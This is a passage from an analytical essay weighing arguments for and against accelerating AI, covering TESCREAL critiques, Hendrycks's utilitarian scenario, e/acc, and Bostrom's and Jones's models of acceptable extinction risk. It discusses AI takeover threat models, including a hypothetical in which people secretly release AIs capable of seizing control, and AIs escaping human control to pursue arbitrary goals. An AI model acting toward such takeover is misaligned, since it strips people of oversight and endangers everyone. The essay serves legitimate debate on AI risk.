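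If the critics are right, the quarrel between people who fear AGI and people who want to race towards it matters less than it seems to. Brennan partly agrees. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays AI is responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are nothing special and that intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would first notice that both parties believe in elections and free speech.

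People with a shared background can still reach different conclusions, and Brennan's main objection is that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as accepting all of them. Effective altruists often come to worry about AI without any interest in becoming posthuman. Torres now defines TESCREAL differently, as the orthodox worldview of Silicon Valley, and a TESCREAList as anyone who accepts that worldview. By that definition, a donor who buys malaria nets and never thinks about space isn't a TESCREAList, and the inclusion of effective altruism in the acronym doesn't show whether she would accept human extinction.

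Companies can use talk of safety to deflect criticism. But if every expression of concern about extinction counts as evasion, nothing an effective altruist says or does could count against the critics' thesis. Testing it would require looking at what people did when caution meant giving up something they valued. The eugenic ancestry doesn't settle the matter either, since a person can inherit an interest in human enhancement from people whose other views she finds disgusting.

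Brennan also turns the accusation against Torres, who in 2021 called for humanity "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation." Brennan replies that for most of history only half of all children lived to fifteen, compared with 96% now, and that premature babies depend on the control of nature that Torres wants to end. Brennan allows that Torres may have meant only the most dangerous technologies. The reply shows that halting innovation would also harm people, but not that continuing it is safe.

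Brennan gives two conflicting explanations of the dispute. The first describes it as purely factual, a question of whether AI or climate change is more likely to kill us. By the end, Brennan says it is "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like." The second explanation is closer to the charge about extinction, because two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether a good future needs biological humans in it.

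### A definition that rules out stopping

Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that study existential risk, criticised the field from inside. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) uses the term "techno-utopian approach" for a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. In their view, this approach pushes people towards the technologies that endanger us.

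1. A future with the most advanced technology possible could contain an enormous amount of value, especially in the lives of posthumans.
2. Failing to realise that value, or losing the capacity to, would be an existential catastrophe, even if humans lived on in peace.
3. We have an overwhelming duty to avoid existential catastrophe.
4. We therefore may not give up advanced technology.
5. Most of the risk to human survival comes from advanced technology.
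6. The approach thus traps humanity on a very dangerous path by calling the alternative a catastrophe.

Cremer and Kemp support the fifth step with the field's own figures. Researchers put the risk of extinction from natural causes at no more than about 0.05% a century. Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, more than three hundred times as high, with nearly all of it coming from human activity. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Ord's includes catastrophes that people survive, and Cremer and Kemp themselves complain that journalists report it as the risk of extinction. But even if only a tenth of Ord's risk were extinction, that would be more than thirty times the natural risk.

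The critics also quote fairly Bostrom's 2002 statement that, under his definition of existential risk, "a failure to develop technological civilization" would itself be an existential disaster.

That definition rules out giving up technology for ever but not waiting, which on Bostrom's arithmetic loses almost none of the future's value. Someone who accepted all six steps could still support a thousand-year ban on advanced AI, provided that humanity could lift it afterwards. Yudkowsky hopes to reach the stars and wants AI research to stop indefinitely, and the two positions are compatible. Cremer and Kemp tend to treat delaying technology as if it were giving it up, so their argument is strongest against people who oppose a permanent halt and much weaker as an explanation of why anyone would oppose a pause.

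Cremer and Kemp also attribute the field's reluctance to call for slowing AI to technological determinism, the belief that powerful technologies will arrive whatever anyone decides. Their main example is Ord's 2020 book, *The Precipice*. It ranks AI as the largest existential risk and acknowledges that slowing development could help, but it recommends research into making AGI safe, not a moratorium. Cremer and Kemp point out that the same field is much more willing to ban dangerous biology, such as experiments that make viruses more infectious. They have seen no convincing argument that bans on biology are easier to enforce, and suggest that the field may treat the two differently because the utopia it imagines needs AI but not deadlier viruses.

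The suspicion is astute, but nobody can confirm it from the texts alone. Balwit replies that longtermists cannot stop technology on their own. She says many would slow it down if they could, but they would lose their chance to influence how companies build it if they called for a halt. Effective altruists who discussed the paper on the movement's forum made a similar point. One said that many people working on AI safety would be thrilled to learn that powerful technologies could be stopped, and that far more money goes into advancing AI. Longtermists who work on making technology safer because they believe nobody can stop it are not content to let humanity go extinct, though they may be wrong that it can't be stopped.

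The evidence on whether bans work is thin on both sides. Cremer and Kemp cite the 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed research. A forum commenter checked their source and found that it also describes decades of technical failure, so the treaty may have banned something nobody could do well. Another commenter, replying to Cremer's post introducing the paper, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, accused the pair of ignoring the case for differential technological development. Cremer had already complained in the post that the field adopted that idea on hardly any peer-reviewed research, while reviewers demanded exceptional proof for any criticism of orthodoxy. One historical case proves little about AI, but Cremer and Kemp were right that people who dismissed bans as impossible had done little to show it.

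One reply, posted on a forum, is that preventing extinction can matter greatly even to someone who doesn't want a techno-utopia. Someone might want eight billion ordinary humans to live happily on Earth for another 100,000 years, and care about future people only 1% as much as about those alive today. With lifespans of eighty years, that future contains ten trillion people. Even at 1%, they count for as much as 100 billion people alive today, about twelve times the present population, so she would make preventing extinction a very high priority without any posthumans. This is a good answer to the claim that only techno-utopians could care so much about extinction, but it doesn't resolve their dilemma. Unlike them, the woman in the example could forbid advanced AI forever without losing anything she values.

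Cremer and Kemp call the techno-utopian approach an "ideal type," which individual writers match to different degrees. They say that most of its adherents don't intend to justify atrocities with it, but they worry that someone else could, as Stalin did with Marx's ideas. They want citizens' assemblies to decide which risks humanity takes. They predict that a diverse group of ordinary people would never sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of reaching an intergalactic utopia, whereas someone following the techno-utopian approach could recommend it.

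The published replies may make the movement look more united against its critics than it was. Cremer reported that some senior scholars had tried to prevent publication because they feared offending funders, and that many effective altruists thanked the two authors privately but didn't want to be named. MacAskill, who had only skimmed the paper, replied that he was sorry and offered to fund detailed criticism of longtermism.

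### From impartiality to the gamble

Hendrycks needs neither posthumans nor a special definition of catastrophe. His AI Frontiers essay starts from total utilitarianism's impartiality between species.

1. The right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, whoever has it.
2. AIs may be able to feel, and if they can, their wellbeing counts as ours does.
3. AIs could become far more numerous than humans and far happier, and could get more pleasure from each watt of power.
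4. The way to produce the most wellbeing would then be to give AIs all the resources, even if humans got none.
5. Nobody can control the future precisely, so we may have to choose between guaranteeing human survival and keeping open the chance of an enormous population of happy AIs.
6. A utilitarian facing that choice may well risk human extinction.
7. Utilitarians have great influence in AI companies, so the danger is real.

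The fourth step follows from multiplication. Suppose a power station can support either a town of 10,000 people with 50 units of wellbeing each or a million AIs with 500 units each. The town has 500,000 units in total and the AIs have 500 million. A total utilitarian would give the AIs the power station, and would do the same with every other power station on Earth. Philosophers have argued against utilitarianism for decades by imagining a "utility monster," a being that turns resources into happiness this efficiently, and Hendrycks thinks AI could make it real.

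However, replacing humanity entirely would gain the utilitarian very little. Hendrycks mentions a compromise from Bostrom's work that reserves 0.01% of resources for humans, a share the AIs would hardly miss. He replies that no one can arrange the future so neatly, so the argument depends on the fifth step. In his example, voters decide to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge of everything. Some utilitarians believe that AIs would make better decisions and that human rule would permanently deprive trillions of AIs of good lives. They secretly release AIs capable of taking over, knowing that this might eventually lead to human extinction.

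Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, and that their ideal might be closer to the compromise. Yet he asks the public to treat the influence of utilitarianism in AI companies as "a severe insider threat," and hopes that the government will eventually block it. This recommendation goes further than his concession allows. His evidence for the seventh step is mainly marriages, shared houses and past employers. These show that effective altruists have close ties to AI companies, but not what any of them would do in his scenario.

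Hendrycks's quotations are mostly accurate, but some don't fully support his argument. The philosopher Peter Singer said that a sentient AI would deserve moral status, perhaps close to that of most humans. That supports the second step, but not the claim that AIs would matter more than we do. Hendrycks also quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI, as writing that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover," and correctly explains that Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by a single person, not with democracy. But he presents this as evidence that utilitarians want to hand control to AIs with utilitarian values, which the quotation doesn't mention. He also relies on Torres, one of longtermism's fiercest opponents, for his account of it.

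Effective altruists answered the essay on their forum. Their most important reply was that an AI that escaped human control would pursue whatever arbitrary goals its training had given it, rather than maximise anyone's wellbeing, and might fill the galaxy with machinery that feels nothing. Until people know how to give an AI the right goals, even someone who wants a universe of happy AIs has the same reason as everyone else to avoid a reckless launch.

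This reply works only if it is possible to wait. Suppose guaranteed human survival is worth one unit and a universe of happy AIs is worth a million. If AIs released today have only a 1% chance of turning out happy, releasing them has an expected value of 10,000, and a total utilitarian with no later opportunity would still do it. If a century of research would raise that chance to 90%, waiting has an expected value of 900,000. The reply therefore defeats the case for rushing, but it fails against Hendrycks's example, in which the utilitarians think the vote will permanently rule out the AI future.

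Another forum reply, which applies even if waiting is impossible, is that AIs might feel nothing or might suffer. If enormous misery were as likely as equally enormous bliss, the two would cancel out, and a total utilitarian would choose the guaranteed human future. This gives utilitarians a reason to keep humans in charge, but it depends on their estimates, and they would lose that reason if they became confident that AIs would be happy.

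A commenter also protested that Hendrycks treats utilitarianism as false because he dislikes its conclusions. Slave owners would have disliked being told that the happiness of slaves counted equally, and they were wrong. The comparison shows that an unwelcome conclusion can be correct. But it doesn't answer the political objection, shared by Hendrycks, Cremer and Kemp, that a small group has no right to stake everyone's lives on a theory most people reject, even if the theory is true.

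Hendrycks's alternative is eigenism, the view that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. On this view, a parent may put her own child first, and humanity may refuse to be replaced. A commenter objected that, in the paper setting out the theory, the family dog has about three-quarters of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

### The premises in dispute

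Both Hendrycks's argument and the replacement claim that Torres attributes to longtermists depend on the premise that a happy AI or posthuman can make up for the absence of humans. Someone who thinks something irreplaceable would be lost with our species can reject both and still care about people a million years from now.

Cremer and Kemp rely instead on the premise that a good future requires technological maturity. Bostrom built that premise into his definition of existential risk, while Balwit treats it as optional. For anyone who agrees with her, a permanent ban on the most dangerous technologies might be a sacrifice worth making.

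Hendrycks also needs the premise that no safer chance will come later. That is a practical question, and no moral theory can answer it.

Finally, the critics assume that people will follow a theory they hold even when it recommends something terrible. Brennan's account of the crazy train suggests that most would refuse, but a company that controls the most powerful AI in the world might need only a few people willing to go along.

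## People who accept a risk of extinction for faster technology

Some people argue openly that faster technology is worth a serious risk of human extinction, or that human extinction would not matter much if AIs carried on. Few of them give longtermist reasons. Some care more about intelligence itself than about who has it, and others want people alive today to get cures that would otherwise arrive after their deaths.

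### Intelligence for its own sake

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for helping to found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. He expects AIs or enhanced humans to succeed us, and gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons: nobody governs humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

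Those are predictions, but Sutton has also expressed approval. Turing Post quotes him as saying that this succession "need not be viewed as bad in any way." The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, reports that he urged people not to resist the rise of AI and thought it unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves. This is close to the replacement claim, but it isn't the gamble claim, because Sutton doesn't say that a chance of everyone dying is worth accepting to get AI sooner. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he thinks that people who benefit from fear of AI have stoked it, which suggests that he considers the danger small and hasn't agreed to run a large one.

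The online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is more devoted to speed. The physicist Guillaume Verdon announced it in a tweet in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos, a date given in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Two months later Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, set out a justification from physics:

1. Matter tends to arrange itself so as to capture more energy from its surroundings, and life began this way.
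2. Intelligence helps living things to find energy, and markets help whole civilisations to find it.
3. The universe therefore favours larger and smarter civilisations.
4. We should follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

They add that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life." Verdon counts himself among the movement's "post-humanists," who think that intelligence must move into non-biological bodies to reach the stars.

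The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. A reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills her nutrients back into the soil. Even if the doctor's chemistry were correct, she would still want the treatment. Verdon and his co-author never weigh the probability of extinction against the benefit of faster technology. They treat people who worry about AGI as alarmists and compare the wish to keep the human form to the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe.

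The movement's name is a play on effective altruism, and its founders defined it partly in opposition to EA. They accused the "anti-AGI factions of EA" of wanting regulation that would slow civilisation down. They also rejected charity, EA's original purpose. Mother Jones quotes Jezos calling it "a waste as it is not a self-sustaining/growing organism like a corporation," and recommending investment in start-ups instead. The two movements disagree about what makes a future good and how to reach it. A total utilitarian would see no value in a galaxy of machines that felt nothing, however much energy they captured. The e/acc founders reply that unconscious intelligences would lose out to conscious ones, but they offer no evidence for this.

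The bluntest statement of the replacement claim is one that Elon Musk attributes to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. In April 2026 Musk testified, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had once asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. In Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk recalls Page answering that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives," and calling him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk was recalling a private conversation more than ten years old to explain why he had helped to found OpenAI as a safer rival to Google, and the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) presents the story as his version of events. Someone could also use the word "speciesist" to express a much milder opinion, that an AI able to feel would deserve as much concern as a person.

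### Cures that come too late

Almost everyone alive today will be dead within a century unless medicine improves enormously. On a person-affecting view, only the years that living people lose matter, so unborn generations are not a reason to favour safety. Extinction would take years from living people, but so would delaying an AI that could cure ageing, and the two losses can be similar.

Bostrom had already seen this in 2003, near the end of *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated that sudden extinction would take about forty years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a disaster on roughly the scale of poverty, hunger and disease. But he thought it rash to assume less than about a 1% chance that some of them would live to enjoy a settled universe. Since they might then live for billions of years, even a small chance could be worth a great deal. He concluded that someone with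 this view should emphasise speed, while balancing the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

He supplied the numbers 23 years later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing it isn't safe, because about 170,000 people die every day. He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has forty years left. With it, he assumes, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when

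(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any risk of extinction below about 97%, but that threshold depends heavily on AI curing ageing. If AI extended people's remaining lives from forty years to only sixty, the highest risk worth taking would be 33%, unless life also became much better.

The choice is rarely between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom next allows safety research to reduce the risk over time. Suppose the risk is 15% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year would cut the risk by 1.5 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and an immediate launch would have had an 85% chance of saving them, so their deaths would lower the average person's chance of survival by about 2.1 points. Launching at once would be better for people overall. If the risk were 50%, a year's wait would cut it by five points and the deaths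 would lower the average chance of survival by only about 1.25, so waiting would be better.

The general rule needs three quantities. Let *m* be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *n* the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which research shrinks the risk, which is about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year. Launching at once gives living people the longest life expectancy if the risk is no higher than

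(*m* − *n*) / (*m* + *r*).

| Yearly fall in the risk | Highest risk at which to launch at once | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None |
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Someone whose risk starts above the highest acceptable level should wait until the risk falls to that level and then launch. If the risk falls by 10% a year, a person who starts at 50% would wait more than nine years and then launch with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

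Bostrom adds three complications. Caring less about distant years usually favours waiting, because most of the promised 1,400 years are distant. A better quality of life after the launch favours hurrying. If each extra year matters less to someone who already has hundreds, more caution makes sense. With moderate values for all three, and the same 50% risk and 10% progress, the best wait is 8.4 years, which still leaves a risk of about 21% at launch.

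He also expects safety research to go fastest once people have the finished system to study. Hence his slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning hurrying to build the system, then pausing, often for a few months or years, before putting it fully to use. The old, the sick and the poor would generally gain more from an earlier launch than the young and comfortable would, so giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the wait further.

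### What the surgery comparison leaves out

A failed launch of superintelligence would also kill people who opposed it and children too young to have an opinion, whereas a patient who chooses surgery risks only his own life. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, commented on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom ignores much of what living people want. They may want their children to have happy lives, or want the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for relatives can also favor an earlier launch, since people have parents with little time left. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he has not written.

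Kulveit's objection is strong even on a person-affecting view. If a woman of seventy would rather die of old age than risk her grandchildren's world, someone who claims to serve living people has to count that preference. One commenter reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20%, falling 10% a year, the best launch date moved from eight months away to eleven years away, by which time the risk would be about 6%. These people could still expect to live about a thousand years.

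Another commenter proposed a different bargain, in which 3% of people get 1,400 years each and the other 97% die immediately. Most people would find this monstrous, but in Bostrom's first calculation it is equivalent to a 97% chance that everyone dies, because the average life expectancy is the same. Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to say he finds such a risk acceptable. He said he meant only to show its effect on life expectancy, and that later versions of the model include more of what matters. The reply is partly fair, but he had headed the table of these results "Acceptable AI-risk," and his abstract describes high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting," so readers could reasonably think he was recommending the gamble.

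Bostrom warns that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. It leaves out future generations, the welfare of digital minds, and the possibility that a bad launch leads to something worse than death. It treats other ways of extending life as a variation on the main case, although a cure for ageing that did not need superintelligence would remove much of the reason to hurry. Bostrom accepts this and calculates that if deaths before the launch became rare, people who care about distant years might be willing to wait decades. But he also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving research into secret military programmes or becoming a permanent ban.

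### How much risk is a richer world worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studies a similar trade using ordinary economic tools. He shows that whether the trade is worth making depends mainly on a person's utility function, the rule that turns consumption into wellbeing. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. Economists also use bounded functions, on which wellbeing never passes a ceiling however much consumption grows. The coefficient of risk aversion, γ, is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher than 1 for bounded utility.

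In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a 1% chance of extinction. He made these numbers up for illustration. Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. As they get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with further growth, and they should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, the ratio of 10% to 1%. With logarithmic utility, they reach this point after forty years, when they are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ = 2, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If AI were twice as dangerous, the stopping point would be five times yearly consumption. Americans already value a year of life at more than that, so they should not use AI at all.

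His second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk at the start. It also allows AI to provide infinite consumption or to raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking in each case.

| Utility function | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
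| Bounded, γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Bounded, γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If utility is bounded, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because people who are already comfortable have little wellbeing left to gain from it. Longer life can justify a larger risk, because a person can trade a chance of dying now for more years later. This is also why Bostrom's thresholds for acceptable risk are so high. An accelerationist who promises abundance therefore has a much weaker case than one who promises a cure for ageing.

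Good evidence shows that individuals are fairly averse to risk, but it comes from choices about their own lives and money. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cautions that using these estimates here assumes the same number describes humanity's willingness to risk extinction. Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people would consider extinction worse, and that counting their view could lower the risks in the table.

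### Barnett's case for acceleration

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, wants faster AI development and has argued for it directly to effective altruists. In his January 2026 essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, he says that nobody can predict what a policy will do over billions of years. He points to housing experts, who disagree about the effects of a regulation over twenty years despite plentiful data. He also argues that no one would accept a devastating war because of a calculation about the next billion years, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently. He therefore judges AI by its effects on people alive now or in the near future.

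Barnett calls extinction an absolute disaster for the eight billion people who would die. He would accept a year's delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that cut it by one. He says AI might have saved nearly a billion people who would die during that decade. That figure is too high, since 170,000 deaths a day come to about 620 million in ten years. But cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million living people, so his conclusion still holds if AI could prevent most of the 620 million deaths.

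By this count, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of about sixteen months. Bostrom's total utilitarian would accept a delay of more than ten million years for the same reduction. Almost all of the difference arises because this count leaves out people who don't yet exist.

The obvious reply is that extinction is an exception to Barnett's rule about prediction. We can't know what a housing law will do in a thousand years, but we know that if everyone dies this century there will be no humans then. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made this point in the discussion of Bostrom's paper. Barnett answers that AIs that destroyed us would probably build their own civilisation, so the distant future would not be empty. The strength of that answer depends on how valuable their civilisation would be. He also wants evidence that delay would permanently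 improve the future, not just postpone the same AI-run world. It is fair to ask this of people who want a pause, but for anyone who thinks losing humanity would be a permanent loss, a modest chance that delay would prevent extinction is enough.

Barnett also thinks that the risk is very low and that waiting would barely reduce it. He draws a comparison with aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics, which became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. The comparison works well for accidents that leave survivors to learn from them, but extinction would leave none. A commenter on his essay replied that gradual change also gives people more time to adapt, so learning from use isn't obviously a reason to go faster.

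Someone else suggested speeding up medical tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing general-purpose AI. Barnett replied that medical progress depends on the wider economy. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because nobody had built the industries to supply their liquid helium. He believes general-purpose agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful. If he is right, there is no safe way to get the cures sooner, and his case depends heavily on his low estimate of the risk.

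### People who hold both sets of premises

None of these arguments for speed depends on the premise that vast numbers of future people matter. Verdon values the growth of intelligence rather than wellbeing, and Barnett sets distant effects aside. Bostrom's 2003 conclusions depended mainly on future generations, but his 2026 paper leaves them out.

Bostrom did as much as anyone to establish the longtermist case for safety. He told his critics that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that it is the view he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it might deserve some votes in a "moral parliament," an imaginary assembly in which each plausible theory has seats in proportion to its credibility. Habryka suspects that Bostrom would give it a major role.

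Even a minor role for future people changes the result a great deal. Take Bostrom's basic model again, with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, and add 100 trillion future people who will live for eighty years each if humanity survives. If they count for nothing, the best wait is eight months and the risk at launch is 19%. If each counts for 1% as much as a living person, the best wait is about 24 years and the risk at launch is 1.6%. If they count in full, it is about eighty years, and the risk is one in 23,000. (These figures ignore the chance that something else destroys humanity during the wait.)

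An effective altruist can also reject longtermism. One participant in the discussion said that some people who devote much of their lives to EA sincerely hold person-affecting views. Such a person could follow Bostrom's reasoning and accept a serious gamble. But the participant put the risk of ruin from AI well above 50% and noted that, even on Bostrom's analysis, a pause of several years often makes sense.

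Jones finds that caring about the distant future can make a gamble more attractive. If AI brings only infinite consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the highest acceptable risk of extinction from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ = 2. If AI also doubles lifespans, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%. Births continue at the same rate in his model while deaths fall, so the population grows faster forever. In a simpler example, a fixed number of people are born each year, so doubling their lifespans permanently doubles the population. A total utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to achieve that.

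This is a longtermist argument for a gamble, but Jones compares using AI now with never using it, and he acknowledges that waiting might lower the risk. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extended the model to allow for pauses, and the corrected results favour a pause in some cases. As with Hendrycks's forced choice, a total utilitarian has reason to take the 50% gamble only if she can't wait for better odds.

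## When longtermist reasoning does favour speed

Waiting for better odds of survival does little harm only if nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. Bostrom estimated that raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, but he left out the risk of extinction during the delay. Longtermists who include that risk can have good reason to hurry for the sake of human survival, which is also why they are usually cautious.

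### The danger of standing still

Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there, while a step risk comes from moving to a new condition and is not reduced just by moving slowly. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism forum, gives asteroids as a typical state risk, because the longer we go without a way to deflect them, the more likely one is to hit us. The entry's clearest example of a step risk is AI. A nuclear standoff is also a state risk, although people created it.

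Suppose a new technology would permanently end a background risk, meaning a yearly chance *r* of extinction that humanity runs while it waits. If the technology arrives Δ*t* years late, humanity has to get through those years without it, and its chance of doing so is e^(−*r*Δ*t*). If the technology arrives at once but brings a one-off risk *x* of killing everyone, the chance of survival is 1 − *x*. The two chances are equal when

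*x* = 1 − e^(−*r*Δ*t*).

With an illustrative background risk of 0.2% a year and ten years saved, *x* is about 2%. If the technology would still be dangerous ten years later, the formula gives roughly the extra risk that hurrying may add.

| Yearly background risk | Ten years saved | A hundred years saved | A thousand years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
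| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Two per cent is about two million times the risk that a ten-year speed-up could justify if its only benefit were starting a billion-year future earlier. But this bargain trades one extinction risk for another, rather than survival for speed. A parent makes a similar trade by accepting the tiny danger of a vaccine because the disease is worse. Someone who cared only about preventing extinction would accept the bargain whenever the one-off risk was below the figure in the table.

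However, the technology has to remove the danger. An AI that could design a vaccine against any virus would not protect against nuclear missiles. If it ended only half of the background risk, getting it ten years sooner would justify only about a 1% added risk of extinction.

Bostrom, who did most to found the field, made an early longtermist argument for faster AI. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, he wrote that getting superintelligence early would be desirable because it would help to reduce other risks. He acknowledged that superintelligence had dangers of its own but thought we would have to face them "at some point no matter what." He later became more cautious. According to *Superintelligence 27*, notes for a reading group on his 2014 book, he judged the ongoing risks of life before AI (state risks) to be low compared with the one-time risk of the transition to AI (step risk),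 and this was a big reason for his doubts about faster computer hardware.

The economist Nicholas Stern's influential estimate of the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, but *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post, cites another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, who thought it at least ten times too high. If Ng is right, getting new technology ten years sooner would justify a risk of no more than 0.1%. For natural causes alone, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate below one in 870,000 a year, which would justify almost no risk. The case for hurrying therefore rests almost entirely on human-made dangers, such as nuclear and biological weapons.

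Waiting also gives researchers time to make the technology safer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, another forum post, weighs that benefit against the background risk. If safety work shrinks the launch risk at a rate *k*, humanity's chance of survival is highest if it launches when the risk has fallen to

*r* / (*r* + *k*).

With a background risk of 0.1% a year and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year, that level is about 1%. The rule has the same form as Bostrom's rule for people alive today, but it allows far less risk than his 19%, because a person is far more likely than humanity to die in any given year. Starting from a 20% risk, someone who wanted humanity to survive would wait about 29 years instead of eight months.

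The model also shows how safety research could backfire. A government that fears invasion might put its own chance of destruction at 1% a year. By the same rule, it would launch once the risk fell below about 9%. If researchers published a technique that cut the risk from 15% to 5%, the government would launch immediately, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

AI may create a state risk of its own, because a dangerous system has more chances to do harm the longer people use it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that slowing down then increases the total risk unless developers use the time well. The same advances take more months, which adds state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged. In Gan's scenario, which uses numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of permanently losing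 control of it. The risk falls to 8% if a company first spends its computing power on safety and then develops its models at the original pace, starting up to a year late. Because the supply of computing power keeps growing, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its total, instead of half, to keep that pace, and can spend the rest on safety.

These figures depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. If it provided none, the delay would only add danger.

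### Growth as a source of safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner has developed the most ambitious longtermist argument for speed. He wrote the first version of *Existential Risk and Growth* while at Columbia University and later revised it with the economist Philip Trammell. In a popular account, *The Risks of Stagnation*, he wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety." Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism all supported the revised paper, so some of the movement's central institutions helped to fund an argument for faster growth, but as a way to make an existential catastrophe less likely.

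The simplest version of the argument assigns each level of technology its own yearly risk of catastrophe. Suppose humanity must spend fifty years at a level where the risk is 0.1% a year and fifty at a level where it is 0.4%, after which it will be permanently safe. The yearly risks add up to 0.25, which gives a 78% chance of survival (e^(−0.25)). If technology advances twice as fast, humanity spends half as long at each level, the total falls to 0.125, and the chance of survival rises to 88%. The more dangerous technology would arrive 25 years earlier, which might reasonably alarm people, but they would be better off. If no level of technology is ever safe enough, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed.

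Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the danger could eventually fall because safety is a luxury. As in Jones's model, people value their lives more relative to further consumption as they get richer, so they become willing to pay more for protection. The yearly risk might rise while a society is too poor to care much about it, then fall as the society spends more on safety. The two economists call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some economists see in pollution.

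In their main model, the yearly risk is proportional to

*A*^α × *x*^β,

where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the fraction of output that people consume instead of giving up for safety. With their illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 2, doubling the level of technology doubles the risk if people go on consuming the same fraction. But they could keep their consumption where it was and devote the whole gain to safety. Then *x* halves, which cuts the risk to a quarter, and the overall risk is half what it was before the advance.

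The result needs β to be larger than α, so that spending on safety can reduce risk by more than new technology adds. It also needs γ, the measure of risk aversion in Jones's model, to be above 1. Otherwise people don't tire of consumption quickly enough, and the remaining risk eventually destroys them. In a simulation with γ = 1.5 and a current extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-run survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that by about 0.7 percentage points. If the jump itself carried an extinction risk of more than about 1.1%, it would do more harm than good.

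### What reverses the result

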